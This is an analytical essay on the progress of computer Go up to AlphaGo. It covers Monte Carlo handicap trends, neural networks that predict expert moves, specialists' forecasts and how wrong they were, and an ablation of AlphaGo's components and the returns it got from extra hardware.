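| August 2011 | Zen | Hayashi, 6 dan | 5 stones | 26 |
| March 2012 | Zen | Takemiya, 9 dan | 4 stones | 22 |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Yoda, 9 dan | 4 stones | not listed |
| March 2015 | DolBaram | Cho, 9 dan | 4 stones | not listed |

More hardware does not explain the progress up to 2012, since Zen did better on 22 cores in four PCs than MoGo had done on 3,200 in a supercomputer. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gain from software, because MCTS makes poor use of many processors. The program cannot use the result of one simulation to choose another that is already running. But Crazy Stone ran on only eight cores in 2008, so most of the improvement must have come from better programs.

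After 2012 the handicap stopped falling. It had gone from nine stones to four in less than four years, and three years later it was still four. On the day that DolBaram beat Cho at four stones, Crazy Stone lost to him at three. In 2014 the amateur 6 dan Franz-Josef Dickhut beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in even games. These are only a few games, and the programs also lost many at the handicaps in the table, so the dates are rough. But Fuego's developers also wrote in IEEE Spectrum that after rapid early gains, progress had been slower for several years.

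*Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go* (Huang and Müller, 2013) lists the known weaknesses of Go programs. Many were poor at handling several fights at once and at recognising seki, where opposing groups live side by side because neither can safely capture the other. Random rollouts are unlikely to find the long sequences of exact moves that settle such positions. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reports that many people in the field by then believed the main bottleneck was the knowledge of Go that programs used to direct the search toward promising moves.

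### Networks that predict expert moves

One source of such knowledge is the record of games between strong players. A programmer can train a policy network on these games to predict the expert's move. Most of the networks for Go were convolutional. They applied the same small set of weights to every part of the board, so a pattern learned in one corner could be recognized anywhere else.

Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski (1994) trained the first convolutional network for Go to predict who would own each part of the board at the end of the game, rather than to predict moves. It learned by self-play, using the temporal-difference method that Tesauro used in backgammon, and beat Wally, a very simple program. NeuroGo, a more elaborate network from 1996, reached only about 13 kyu on the full board.

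Sutskever and Nair (2008) trained a small convolutional network on expert moves. It predicted 34.6% of them correctly, about as many as the best methods of the time, but could not play at any reasonable level. When they left the previous moves out of its input, accuracy fell to 21.8%, so the network had probably learned in part to play near the last stone.

Much deeper networks followed. Clark and Storkey, at the University of Edinburgh, published one in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014), in the same month as Maddison and colleagues. Tian and Zhu presented Facebook's Darkforest the next year in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015). The table compares these networks when they play their most probable move without search.

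| Network | Layers | Expert moves predicted | Playing strength without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever and Nair (2008) | 2 | 34.6% | Very weak |
| Clark and Storkey (2014) | 8 | 41.1% and 44.4% on two sets of games | Beat GNU Go in 85–91% of games, about 4–5 kyu |
| Maddison and colleagues (2014) | 12 | 55.2% | Beat GNU Go in 97% of games |
| Tian and Zhu (2015) | 12 | about 57% | 3 dan on KGS |

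Before December 2014, published prediction accuracies gave little reason to expect that deep networks could play Go well. The best earlier predictor, which was not a deep network, predicted 41% of expert moves in 2013 but still played poorly. Clark and Storkey trained a smaller network that predicted only 37% of expert moves, yet it beat GNU Go in about 70% of games. They left out the previous moves so that the network would have to judge the position instead of basing its predictions on where the experts had just played.

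Deeper networks played much better. In the experiments of Maddison and colleagues, a three-layer network predicted 48% of expert moves and won 62% of its games against GNU Go, while a twelve-layer network predicted 55% and won 97%. By the Elo formula, the deeper network was about 530 points stronger, though results against a single weak opponent may exaggerate the difference. The twelve-layer network was about level with Pachi, a stronger, open-source MCTS program, when Pachi ran 10,000 rollouts a move, but won only 11% of games when Pachi ran 100,000.

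They also used the network to guide which moves a tree search examined. The program could play 47,000 rollouts a second but evaluate only about 850 positions with the network, so they let the search continue without waiting and added the network's output to the tree when it arrived, about 0.15 seconds late. The combination beat the network alone in 68% of games with 10,000 rollouts a move, and in 87% with 100,000. Ten times as many rollouts added about 200 rating points, or 60 per doubling, somewhat less than in chess.

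### Graphics processors and the results of 2012

Convolutional networks had existed for decades, so theory does not explain why they started to play Go well only in 2014. Running a network mostly involves multiplying numbers by weights and adding the results, and many of these operations can run in parallel. Graphics processors suit this work because they were designed to compute many pixels at once. The twelve-layer network of Maddison and colleagues had 630 million connections, each requiring one multiplication per position. One consumer graphics card evaluated 128 positions in 0.15 seconds, which is more than 500 billion multiplications a second.

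The result that convinced many researchers came from image recognition. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used graphics processors to train a large, deep convolutional network to name the objects in photographs. The correct name was missing from its five best guesses for only 15.3% of pictures, far fewer than with traditional systems. By 2014 deeper networks had cut this error rate to about 7%. Maddison and colleagues, who included Sutskever, cited these results as a reason to expect deep networks to do well in Go.

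With enough compute, researchers could also do without some clever network design. A Go position means the same thing when rotated or reflected, so one game record can provide eight. Clark and Storkey trained their network for four days on a single graphics processor, and training on all eight versions would have taken almost a month. They therefore built the symmetry into the network's weights, which raised accuracy by nearly two percentage points in a smaller test network. Maddison and colleagues found that a similar technique raised accuracy by one point in a three-layer network but didn't improve a larger six-layer one. They had 50 graphics processors and trained on rotated and reflected positions instead.

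### Darkforest

Facebook's team started work on Darkforest in May 2015 and put it on KGS at the end of August, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017). Darkforest's match results make it possible to roughly separate the effects of compute and engineering, which is rare in this literature. The table shows how each network, playing without search, did against Pachi running 10,000 rollouts a move, with the wins converted into rating points.

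| Network | Games won | Approximate gain in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Small, about the size of Maddison and colleagues' | 43% | – |
| Larger network | 72% | 205 |
| Trained to predict three moves ahead, on professional games | 89% | 200 |
| Step size of gradient descent tuned | 94% | 130 |

On these figures, a larger network accounted for about two fifths of the gain, and better training for the rest. The first step is the least certain, because Tian and Zhu do not say whether they trained the small and larger networks in the same way. The program predicted moves only about two percentage points more accurately than Maddison and colleagues' network, so accuracy was again a poor measure of how much stronger the program had become.

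Tian and Zhu then added tree search. With 75,000 rollouts per move and 44 graphics processors, the program held a rank of 5 dan on KGS, about as strong as Zen and Crazy Stone. It came third in a tournament in January 2016, after a bug in its time management made it lose a game it was winning. Two researchers with Facebook's hardware had thus matched the best older programs in well under a year, using a method that had been public since December 2014.

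### The literature in mid-2015

By mid-2015, a careful reader could have predicted AlphaGo's general method. Clark and Storkey had called combining a deep network with MCTS the obvious next step, and Maddison and colleagues had shown that it worked. Tree search also seemed to suit the network, because it was good at judging whether large groups would survive, which the network sometimes got wrong. There was evidence that larger networks would be better still. One of Maddison and colleagues' networks predicted moves almost as well in unseen games as in its training games (54.5% against 55%), so it was not just memorising and could be made larger.

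Readers of the paper by Maddison and colleagues could even have guessed who would make the breakthrough. Two of the four researchers who wrote the paper worked at DeepMind and a third at another Google laboratory, and they wrote that their overall goal was a strong Go program.

The date was much harder to predict. If the handicap in games against professionals had kept falling as it did from 2008 to 2012, programs would have played them on even terms by about early 2015, but the trend from 2012 to 2015 implied that they never would. In 2010 Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who wrote the Go program Leela, argued that Go programs gained strength from faster hardware just as chess programs did, and would eventually surpass humans. He did not say when, in the argument quoted by the Chessprogramming wiki's *Go* (2018).

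By a rough calculation, faster hardware alone might have taken about 23 years to close a four-stone gap. At 230 rating points a stone, the gap is about 920 points. If each doubling of rollouts added 60 points, closing it would take about 15 doublings, or 23 years if speed doubled every 18 months. Google could buy enough hardware for several of those doublings at once, and better networks could replace others, but nobody had published a measurement of how much stronger the networks would get.

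The published work also lacked a network that could estimate who was winning. Maddison and colleagues had trained theirs to choose moves, and they noted that many researchers thought it impossible to learn an evaluation function for Go. Darkforest had no evaluation network either, and it only matched the best existing programs. From the public evidence, a reader could reasonably have expected a new strongest program within a year or two, but not one that would beat a professional 5–0 without a handicap that October.

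## What specialists predicted for Go

Before DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui in January 2016, few people had predicted when computers would beat the best Go players, and most of those who had gave only a sentence or two of reasoning. The table lists forecasts of when computers would beat professionals or the world champion, with errors measured from March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

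| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Basis | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut, astrophysicist | 1997 | Perhaps 100 years or more | Weakness of existing programs | 81 years too late |
| Jonathan Schaeffer, games researcher | 2001 | "Many decades" | Judgement | At least 15 years too late, if "many" means three or more |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, designer of Deep Blue's chips | 2007 | Within 10 years | Calculation from hardware | None |
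| Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | 2011 | About 4 years | Trend in program strength | 1 year too early |
| Ken Thompson, chess programmer | 2012 | "Way, way out" | Judgement | No date |
| Audience of computer scientists | 2012 | 10 years or more, with one exception | Show of hands | At least 6 years too late |
| Textbook on reinforcement learning | 2012 | Learning methods unsuited to Go | Difficulty of evaluating positions | No date, wrong about the method |
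| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | 2014 | About 10 years | Trend in program strength | 8 years too late |
| Rémi Coulom, author of Crazy Stone | 2014 | "Maybe ten years" | Judgement | 8 years too late |
| Jonathan Schaeffer | 2014 | "Soon" | Progress since 2006 | No date, but right |
| Michael Bowling, poker researcher | 2015 | At most 5 years | Judgement | None |

These errors change slightly if the milestone is dated differently. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* uses May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. Measured against that date, Yamashita's forecast was two years too early and the late forecasts were each a year less late, but Hsu and Bowling were still right.

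### Forecasts before Monte Carlo tree search

The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) reported Hut's hundred-year prediction shortly after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. He reasoned that a reasonably intelligent person could learn Go and beat every existing program within a few months. This was evidence that the programs were weak, but it didn't show how fast they were improving.

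The same article shows by calculation why programmers had written off search. Looking 14 moves ahead in Go, even with pruning, would mean examining about 10^16 positions. At Deep Blue's speed, this would take 50 million seconds, or about a year and a half, for a single move. David Fotland, who wrote The Many Faces of Go, called brute force "completely and utterly worthless" for Go. His program recognised about 1,100 patterns, used about 200 strategic ideas, and considered only five or ten moves a turn. A century was not an absurd guess if progress depended on programmers writing down human knowledge one rule at a time.

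Schaeffer knew far more about game programs than Hut did, and he later created a perfect checkers player. *Google's Go triumph is a milestone for artificial intelligence research* (Cowling and Devlin, 2016) quotes his 2001 opinion that a program of world-championship calibre would "take many decades of research and development". By 2014 he thought it plausible that a computer would soon beat the top players. "Ten years ago, I thought that wouldn't happen in my lifetime," he told IEEE Spectrum. Between the two forecasts, researchers had developed Monte Carlo tree search, and Schaeffer's colleagues had built one of the programs that used it. In 2001 he had in effect assumed that no such method would appear.

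The most precise forecast of the 1990s was about amateur play, so it is not in the table. In 1997 the programmer Darren Cook asked Go programmers and others when a program would reach 1 dan and when one would beat the world champion. John Tromp, a researcher who played at about 1 dan, thought the answers were too optimistic. According to computer-go.info, he wondered whether people would give the same answers with $1,000 at stake. He offered to bet that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011, and Cook accepted.

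In December 2010 Tromp beat The Many Faces of Go by four games to nil. He lost a rematch against Zen by three games to one in January 2012, according to *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (Ball, 2012). A forecast made 13 years ahead had come true with about a year to spare. However, Tromp might have lost in 2010 if he had played Zen instead. A forum user called yoyoma noted in *Computers reach 5d on KGS* that Zen had held a rank of 3 dan on KGS since August 2010. On paper, this made it about two ranks stronger than Tromp.

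### Hsu's machine a million times faster than Deep Blue

Hsu wrote in IEEE Spectrum in 2007 that a Go machine of world-champion strength "can be built within 10 years", using the brute-force search that had worked in chess. He noted that the leading Go programmers all belittled brute force, as chess researchers once had. He gave a full calculation, so readers can check each step.

Hsu first addressed the size of the search tree. He counted about 200 moves a turn in Go, so even with alpha-beta pruning, Deep Blue's usual 12-ply search would take 200⁶ positions, about 21,000 times as many as in chess. He expected adding null-move pruning to reduce this to about 200³, or 8 million, positions, and concluded that a machine no faster than Deep Blue could search 12 plies deep in Go.

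Evaluating the positions at the end of the search was harder. Hsu estimated that settling whether one group of stones survives could require searching between 1,000 and 1,000,000 positions. A board often has more than ten unsettled groups, and they affect one another. In the worst case these numbers multiply, and evaluating the whole board requires searching a million to the tenth power positions. Hsu hoped to avoid this by storing the result of each local search and reusing it until a nearby move made it out of date. If that worked, evaluating the whole board would take about as much searching as settling one group, and the machine would have to be between a thousand and a million times as fast as Deep Blue.

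He reached a million by multiplying three gains:

1. A single chip made with the technology of 2007 could be more than 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue.
2. A machine with 480 of these chips would be at least 100 times as fast as one chip.
3. Ten more years of Moore's law would make the chips another 100 times as fast.

200 million × 100 × 100 × 100 = 200 trillion positions a second.

The last two factors are easy to check. Deep Blue had run at about a fifth of its theoretical peak, and a fifth of 480 is 96. Speed that doubles every 18 months grows 102-fold in ten years. For the first factor, readers had to trust Hsu's experience as a chip designer.

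Even so, this calculation does not really explain the ten-year estimate. Hsu's gut feeling was that a trillion positions a second would be enough, with some optimisation, and the first two gains alone give two trillion. If he was right, the chips of 2007 were already fast enough, and most of the ten years would go to writing the software or waiting for cheaper hardware.

The software depended on reusing stored results, which had failed in chess because it made the search tree three or four times smaller but slowed the program down by the same factor. Hsu expected it to work better on the larger Go board, where most fights are local, and was organising a student project at Microsoft Research Asia to test this. He also assumed that top Go players calculate about as deeply as top chess players, so 12 plies would be enough. For chess, he had Thompson's measurements of how much each extra ply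 improved play, but he had no similar measurements for Go.

AlphaGo then won with a method that Hsu had dismissed. He had written that Monte Carlo techniques "won't play a significant role" in beating the best players, according to a Wired article excerpted in the blog post *The Mystery of Go* (2014). Hsu favored brute force, as did the chess website ChessBase, which in *Forget chess* considered it far more likely to succeed first than any simulation of human intuition.

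Hsu was right that Go specialists were too quick to assume that methods from chess had nothing to offer, and that a hundredfold gain in hardware would matter. But his argument supports a date only for a brute-force machine. No such machine ever challenged the top players, and an investor who relied on the article and paid for custom chips would have lost money. If deep networks had become practical five years later than they did, Hsu's forecast would probably have failed, though his reasoning would have been just as good, because the best Monte Carlo programs were stuck at four handicap stones.

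Ten years is also a common forecast. Herbert Simon gave it for chess in 1957, and Coulom and Bostrom gave it for Go in 2014. If people keep forecasting ten years, one of them will eventually be right by chance.

### Forecasts from 2011 to 2015

Monte Carlo tree search gave forecasters a trend to extrapolate. Zen's rank on KGS rose from 1 dan in 2009 to 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in early 2012, according to *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go* (Leitl, 2012). In 2011 Yamashita extrapolated the trend in program strength and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage reports this forecast in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) and considers it one year off.

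A simple version of the calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose the best professionals were five stones stronger than Zen in early 2012. Zen had gained four ranks in about three years. At that rate, it would have caught up with them in a little under four more years, around the end of 2015.

Bostrom extended a similar trend in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and got a very different date. He wrote that programs were improving by about one dan a year and, if this continued, might beat the world champion in about a decade. That implies a gap of about ten ranks. He may have counted each professional grade as a full rank, although these grades are much closer together than amateur ones. Two people who roughly agreed on the rate of progress could therefore differ by several years because they disagreed about how much programs still had to improve.

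Some Go players expected even faster progress. In March 2012, after a fast-playing version of Zen had reached 6 dan, yoyoma (2012) asked in *Computers reach 6d on KGS* how long it would be until a program consistently held 7 dan. Of 27 voters, 22 chose less than two years. Zen took almost four years to reach 7 dan, and nobody had voted for the three-to-five-year option. One player in the discussion recalled a professional's move whose value becomes clear only after a 21-move sequence, and he found it hard to imagine Monte Carlo search playing at that level.

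Others were far more confident in human players. In January 2012, a strong amateur wrote in the forum thread *Rerun of the Tromp-Taylor bet* that no computer would beat him in the next 20 years.

The show of hands in the table took place in June 2012, at the Association for Computing Machinery's celebration of the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. About 33 winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, were due to attend. A panel moderator asked Thompson when a computer would crack Go, and he predicted "way, way out". The moderator then polled the audience, starting at 100 years and counting down in steps of ten. Only one man said less than ten years, and people laughed.

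This was a poor survey, though some people have since treated it as a forecast by the world's leading computer scientists. The audience included people who were not prizewinners, and many people never raised a hand. It was also unclear whether "90 years" meant about 90 or at most 90. Someone who expected a win in nine or ten years could have raised a hand at "ten" and lowered it at "less than ten".

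Thompson had also just told the audience about a computer chess championship around 1980, where everyone else had predicted that a computer would beat the world champion much sooner than one did. He had predicted 2011, which was 14 years too late.

The textbook on reinforcement learning was more specific about the obstacle. It said that learning methods could hardly work well in Go because the value of a position was so difficult to represent and learn, and that search with random sampling worked better for the time being. It suggested looking for new methods that could learn accurate values for complex games and still evaluate positions quickly. AlphaGo's value network, which learned from self-play, was a method of this kind, though the textbook did not predict that one would come soon.

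Coulom gave his forecast in March 2014, after Crazy Stone had beaten the professional Norimoto Yoda with four handicap stones. A Wired reporter asked him when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," he said. "But I do not like to make predictions." The reporter thought even ten years might be too optimistic. Programmers agreed almost unanimously that computers would win eventually, but many Go players were not so sure.

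Two readers commented on the article's excerpt in *The Mystery of Go* that May. One asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning on Go. He did not expect this method, which later worked, to match the best programs. The other also guessed ten years, but added that the date was hard to predict because so little money went into Go research.

Opinion had begun to shift by the end of that year. The Chessprogramming wiki lists a December 2014 MIT Technology Review article with the headline claim that neural networks looked set to "thrash" the best human players. In 2015 Brundage asked Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long it would take to build a superhuman Go program, and Bowling said five years at most. Brundage also cites Alex Champandard, who recalled that game AI experts at a meeting about a year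 earlier had generally agreed that Google or another company could speed up progress in Go with a concerted effort.

Both recollections are plausible, but Brundage published them after AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, and people are more likely to remember and repeat a prediction that came true.

### The Metaculus forecast

The forecasting website Metaculus has a better record of what people thought just before the announcement, because its users entered probabilities at the time. On 22 December 2015, a user posted a question about Go titled *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (Adrian, 2015). The combined forecast rose from 30% before the Fan Hui match to 90% afterwards, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021).

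They changed their minds because of the announcement. AlphaGo had played the match two months before the question opened, so until then the users were giving a 30% chance to something it had already shown it could do. By the time the question closed on 1 March, 131 people had made forecasts. Their combined score on the site was −4.4, compared with 0 for answering 50% throughout, because the weeks of doubt roughly cancelled out the weeks of confidence.

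Still, 30% is a high probability for people who supposedly expected to wait another decade. If the chance of a win is the same every year, and a win within ten years is as likely as not, the chance in any one year is

1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 6.7%.

A 30% chance each year gives about an even chance of a win within two years. But Metaculus users were not Go specialists, and by December 2015 they could have heard about Facebook's Darkforest. Their forecast was also only for a win against some professional. Even after the announcement, they gave AlphaGo only about a 64% chance of beating Lee Sedol.

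### Who expected another decade

DeepMind claimed in its paper that AlphaGo had come a decade early, and the claim spread as soon as the paper was published. On 28 January 2016, Cowling and Devlin, AI researchers at the University of York, wrote that such a program had until then "seemed at least ten years out of reach", but they did not name anyone who had thought so.

Brundage, who names only Coulom, knew of no rigorous attempt to collect expert opinion on Go and suspected that people had picked the forecasts that suited the story. Cook's survey came closest to being systematic, but it was informal and by then 18 years old.

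Coulom's opinion carries some weight, since his work had led to all the strongest programs of the time. But it was a single reluctant answer to a reporter, and he may have been thinking of small teams like his own. Of the people in the table who gave forecasts in 2014 or 2015, Coulom and Bostrom said about ten years, while Schaeffer and Bowling expected it sooner. Before the announcement, Brundage and others had also said publicly that Coulom was too pessimistic.

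A leading Go programmer thought a win might take another ten years, but there is no good evidence that most experts agreed. Many people were surprised in January 2016, but someone who expected a win in 2018 or 2020 would have been surprised too.

### Trend forecasts and judgements

Brundage argues that the few people who extended a trend did better than those who relied on intuition, as research on forecasting would suggest. The table seems to support this, since the forecasts based on trends or calculations were wrong by zero, one and eight years, whereas judgements were wrong by up to 81.

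Most of this difference comes from Hut and Schaeffer, who made their forecasts before Monte Carlo tree search existed and so had no useful trend to extend. From 2011 on, the table has two trend forecasts, one nearly right and the other eight years too late. Among the judgements, Bowling was right, Coulom was eight years too late, and the audience in 2012 was at least six years too late. These are too few cases to establish a general rule.

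The cases are also not a fair sample. A reporter had good reason to print Hut's estimate of a hundred years because it was striking, as did Brundage to mention Yamashita's prediction because it came close. If another programmer extrapolated the same ratings in 2011 and arrived at 2030, nobody had much reason to mention it later.

Yamashita was also lucky in his timing, because the trend he used stalled soon after he made his forecast. Brundage concedes that Yamashita would probably have adjusted the forecast if he had repeated the exercise in early 2015, with four more years of data. He would have chosen a later date, which would have been less accurate. Progress then jumped because of deep networks and DeepMind's resources, which no one could have foreseen from the old ratings.

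Brundage's remedy is to make separate forecasts for different levels of effort, data and hardware. The experts at Champandard's gathering came close to this when they agreed that a company like Google could speed up progress. But none of the forecasters in the table gave a separate date for that case.

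## How AlphaGo worked and what each part contributed

AlphaGo was the kind of concerted effort by a large company that the forecasters had left out of their predictions. Nature received DeepMind's paper on 11 November 2015, a month after the match against Fan Hui. The paper is unusually helpful for separating the causes of the win because the team removed parts of the program, ran it on machines of very different sizes, and published the rating of every version.

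AlphaGo had four learned parts.

| Part | Learned from | Training time | Role during a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised policy network | 28 million positions from human games | 3 weeks | Suggested moves to search |
| Self-play policy network | 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself | 1 day | None |
| Value network | 30 million positions from self-play | 1 week | Estimated who was winning |
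| Rollout policy | 8 million positions from human games | Not given | Played simulated games to the end |

The three networks each trained on 50 graphics processors, and training all of them on a single processor would have taken about four years. The self-play network was used only before the match, to play the games from which the value network learned.

### Predicting human moves

Silver and colleagues started with 160,000 games by strong players on KGS. They held back a million positions for testing and trained on the rest, turned and reflected in all eight ways. If p is the probability that the network gives to the move the human played, the training rule is

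change in w = step size × (slope of log p with respect to w).

The network computes a raw score for each move and converts the scores into probabilities. If p is the probability it gives the human move, the slope of log p with respect to that move's score is 1 − p. The rule therefore raises the score in proportion to 0.8 when p is 0.2, but only in proportion to 0.1 when p is 0.9, so human moves to which the network gave low probabilities change the weights most.

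Little of this was new. Maddison and his three colleagues (2014) all worked on AlphaGo too, and their earlier network had 12 layers to the new one's 13. *AlphaGo*, the blog post that announced the program (Silver and Hassabis, 2016), gave the new network's accuracy as 57% and the previous record as 44%, which makes the advance look much larger than it was. The AlphaGo paper gives 44% as the best result from *other* research groups. Maddison and colleagues had already reached 55%, and the network that played Fan Hui was 55.4% accurate.

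The 57% came from a slower version that the team chose not to use. It had more filters in each layer (a filter is a small set of weights that scans the board for one pattern) and averaged its predictions over all eight orientations of the board. It took 55 milliseconds to process a position instead of 5. The slower network won 69% of its games against the match network without search, but only 5% inside AlphaGo's search, where speed mattered.

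AlphaGo's networks received each position as a stack of 48 grids, most of them computed by hand-written rules. Besides the stones themselves, the grids recorded how recently each stone had been played, how many empty points adjoined each group, how many stones a move would capture, and whether a move would work in a ladder, a forced chase that can run across the board. To measure how much these inputs helped, the team gave the policy network fewer of them and played that version against the match version. With little more than the stones, AlphaGo won 15% of games. Adding the recent moves raised this to 34%. The remaining grids, which contain most of the hand-written knowledge, therefore added about 115 rating points.

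### Self-play and the value network

The self-play network began with the supervised network's weights. It then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, so that it would not learn tricks that worked only against its latest version. The rule is the same as before, with one extra factor:

change in w = step size × z × (slope of log p with respect to w).

Here p is the probability the network gave to the move it actually played, and z is +1 if it won the game and −1 if it lost. Williams had published this method in 1992.

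After a day of training, the self-play network won more than 80% of its games against the supervised one. Playing without search, it also won 85% against Pachi at 100,000 rollouts a move, whereas Maddison and colleagues' network had won 11%. Self-play was not the only reason for the improvement, because in DeepMind's later tournament the supervised network alone won 55% of its games against Pachi at 400,000 rollouts.

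AlphaGo's search worked better with the supervised policy network than with the stronger one trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues presume this is because human players collectively choose a variety of promising moves, while self-play trains a network to concentrate on the single best one. Self-play therefore helped AlphaGo only through the value network, which did better when trained on the self-play network's games than on the supervised network's games. The team doesn't report the size of that difference, so readers can't work out from the paper how many rating points self-play added.

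The accurate value network was the main novelty. Earlier networks that learned to evaluate Go positions by self-play had reached only a weak amateur level. To keep the value network from memorising games, as DeepMind's first one had, the team generated each training example in five steps:

1. Choose a move number U at random between 1 and 450.
2. Let the supervised network play the first U − 1 moves.
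3. Play move U at random from all the legal moves.
4. Let the self-play network play both sides to the end.
5. Keep only the position just after the random move, together with the result.

The random move made the positions more varied. The method was very wasteful because it kept only one position from each game. The paper does not give the time this took, but the self-play stage played 1.28 million games a day on 50 graphics processors. At that rate, 30 million games would take about 23 days, or more than three years on a single graphics processor like the one Clark and Storkey used. Anyone could have thought of using one position per game, but few university groups could have afforded to try it in 2015.

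The team tested the value network on positions from human games, comparing its estimates with the actual results. A single evaluation by the network was consistently more accurate than the average of 100 rollouts with AlphaGo's fast rollout policy. It was almost as accurate as 100 rollouts played by the self-play network, which take 15,000 times as much computation. That ratio is about what one would expect, since 100 games of 150 moves each require 15,000 network evaluations.

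### One simulation through the tree

The rollout policy was much like those in older programs. It chose moves using small patterns of stones and predicted only 24% of human moves. But it took 2 microseconds to choose a move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network, and one processor thread could play about 1,000 complete games a second. The team added one new technique, storing moves that the search had favoured so that the rollouts tended to repeat them wherever the same local pattern appeared.

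To decide which move to simulate next, AlphaGo picked the one with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P is the probability from the supervised policy network, n is the number of simulations of this move, and N is the number for all moves from the position. AlphaGo used c = 5. Rosin had published a rule of this kind in 2011. The earlier UCT rule gives an untried move an infinite bonus, so a program that follows it strictly has to try all 250 or so legal moves before it can repeat any. With the policy network's probability in the formula, AlphaGo could ignore most legal moves.

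The moves in this example are invented, but the constants are AlphaGo's. There have been 100 simulations so far.

| Move | P | n | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 60 | 0.12 | 0.410 | 0.530 |
| B | 0.30 | 34 | 0.16 | 0.429 | 0.589 |
| C | 0.05 | 6 | −0.10 | 0.357 | 0.257 |
| D | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The program descends the tree through B. Up to 40 threads search the tree at once, and they would waste computation if they all followed B. The program therefore temporarily adds three lost rollouts to B's record, which lowers B's score to 0.514. The next thread chooses A, which now has a score of 0.536. Meanwhile, the first thread applies the same rule to the opponent's replies and continues until it reaches the edge of the tree.

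**Evaluation.** AlphaGo judges the new position in two ways. Say the value network gives v = 0.30, a slight advantage, but the rollout ends in a loss, so z = −1. AlphaGo mixes the two with a weight λ = 0.5:

V = (1 − λ)v + λz = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.35.

**Update.** The program removes the three imaginary losses and adds the real result. B now has 35 simulations and an average of (34 × 0.16 − 0.35)/35 = 0.145. Its score falls to 0.564, still ahead of A's 0.532, so the next simulation follows B again. (AlphaGo actually keeps separate averages for the value network and the rollouts, because the network's answers arrive later.)

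AlphaGo adds a position to its search tree once the move leading to it has had more than about 40 simulations. It also queues the position for the policy network, and uses rough move probabilities based on patterns until the network's probabilities arrive. The program adjusts the simulation threshold as it runs so that positions join the queue no faster than the graphics processors can handle them.

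When time ran out, AlphaGo played the move it had simulated most often. Earlier programs had combined rollouts with other evaluations, but not with a deep value network. The policy network also made some older techniques redundant. AlphaGo had no opening book, and it did not use RAVE, a method that had helped MoGo, because RAVE no longer seemed to add anything.

### What each part was worth

The team rated AlphaGo with different parts removed, on one machine with 48 ordinary processors and 8 graphics processors and 5 seconds a move.

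| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and rollouts | 2890 |
| Policy network and rollouts | 2416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2177 |
| Value network and rollouts | 2077 |
| Value network only | 1655 |
| Policy network only, no search | 1517 |
| Rollouts only | 1457 |

On the same scale, Crazy Stone was rated 1929, Zen 1888 and Pachi 1298. Full AlphaGo won 494 of its 495 games against other programs. It still won 77% of games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen when it gave them four handicap stones.

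How much each part added depends on the order in which the parts are combined. When the policy network is added to rollouts first, it gains 959 points and the value network then gains 474. In the other order, the value network gains 620 and the policy network 813. Either way, the policy network contributed more, although it was the part others had already published. Without a value network, AlphaGo would still have been almost 500 points stronger than Crazy Stone. A reader of the 2014 papers could have foreseen a program of that kind, though perhaps not how strong it would be.

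Tree search was also essential. The supervised policy network on its own was about 400 Elo points weaker than Crazy Stone. The self-play network would have been stronger, but if it beat the supervised one 80% of the time, it was only about 240 points better, which is not enough to close the gap. Brundage wrote that AlphaGo outperformed all existing programs "even without MCTS", but he seems to have meant a version that lacked only the rollouts and still searched a tree.

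These ratings are less precise than they look, because a single scale does not fit the results very well. The policy network without search won 48% of its games against the version with the value network and rollouts, but that version's rating is 560 points higher, which implies a win rate of about 4% under the Elo formula. Different opponents might have produced noticeably different gaps. The opponents ran on less hardware than AlphaGo, with 32 processors for Crazy Stone, 8 for Zen and no graphics processors for either. None of them had a deep network, so we cannot tell from the tournament how much of AlphaGo's lead came from deep networks in general and how much from DeepMind's skill in building them.

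### Returns to hardware

The team gave AlphaGo two seconds per move in the hardware tests. The last column below shows the average gain in rating per doubling of the number of graphics processors.

| Graphics processors | Ordinary processors | Search threads | Elo rating | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 40 | 2181 | – |
| 2 | 48 | 40 | 2738 | 557 |
| 4 | 48 | 40 | 2850 | 112 |
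| 8 | 48 | 40 | 2890 | 40 |
| 64 | 428 | 12 | 2937 | 16 |
| 112 | 764 | 24 | 3079 | 176 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 40 | 3140 | 94 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 64 | 3168 | 42 |

Adding a second graphics processor improved AlphaGo's play enormously. A single processor, shared by the policy and value networks, takes about 5 milliseconds to evaluate a position. It can therefore evaluate only about 400 positions in two seconds, which is probably too few to guide the search properly. Adding more processors after the second helped much less. With 8 graphics processors, AlphaGo won 57% of its games against the version with 4, which could easily be luck.

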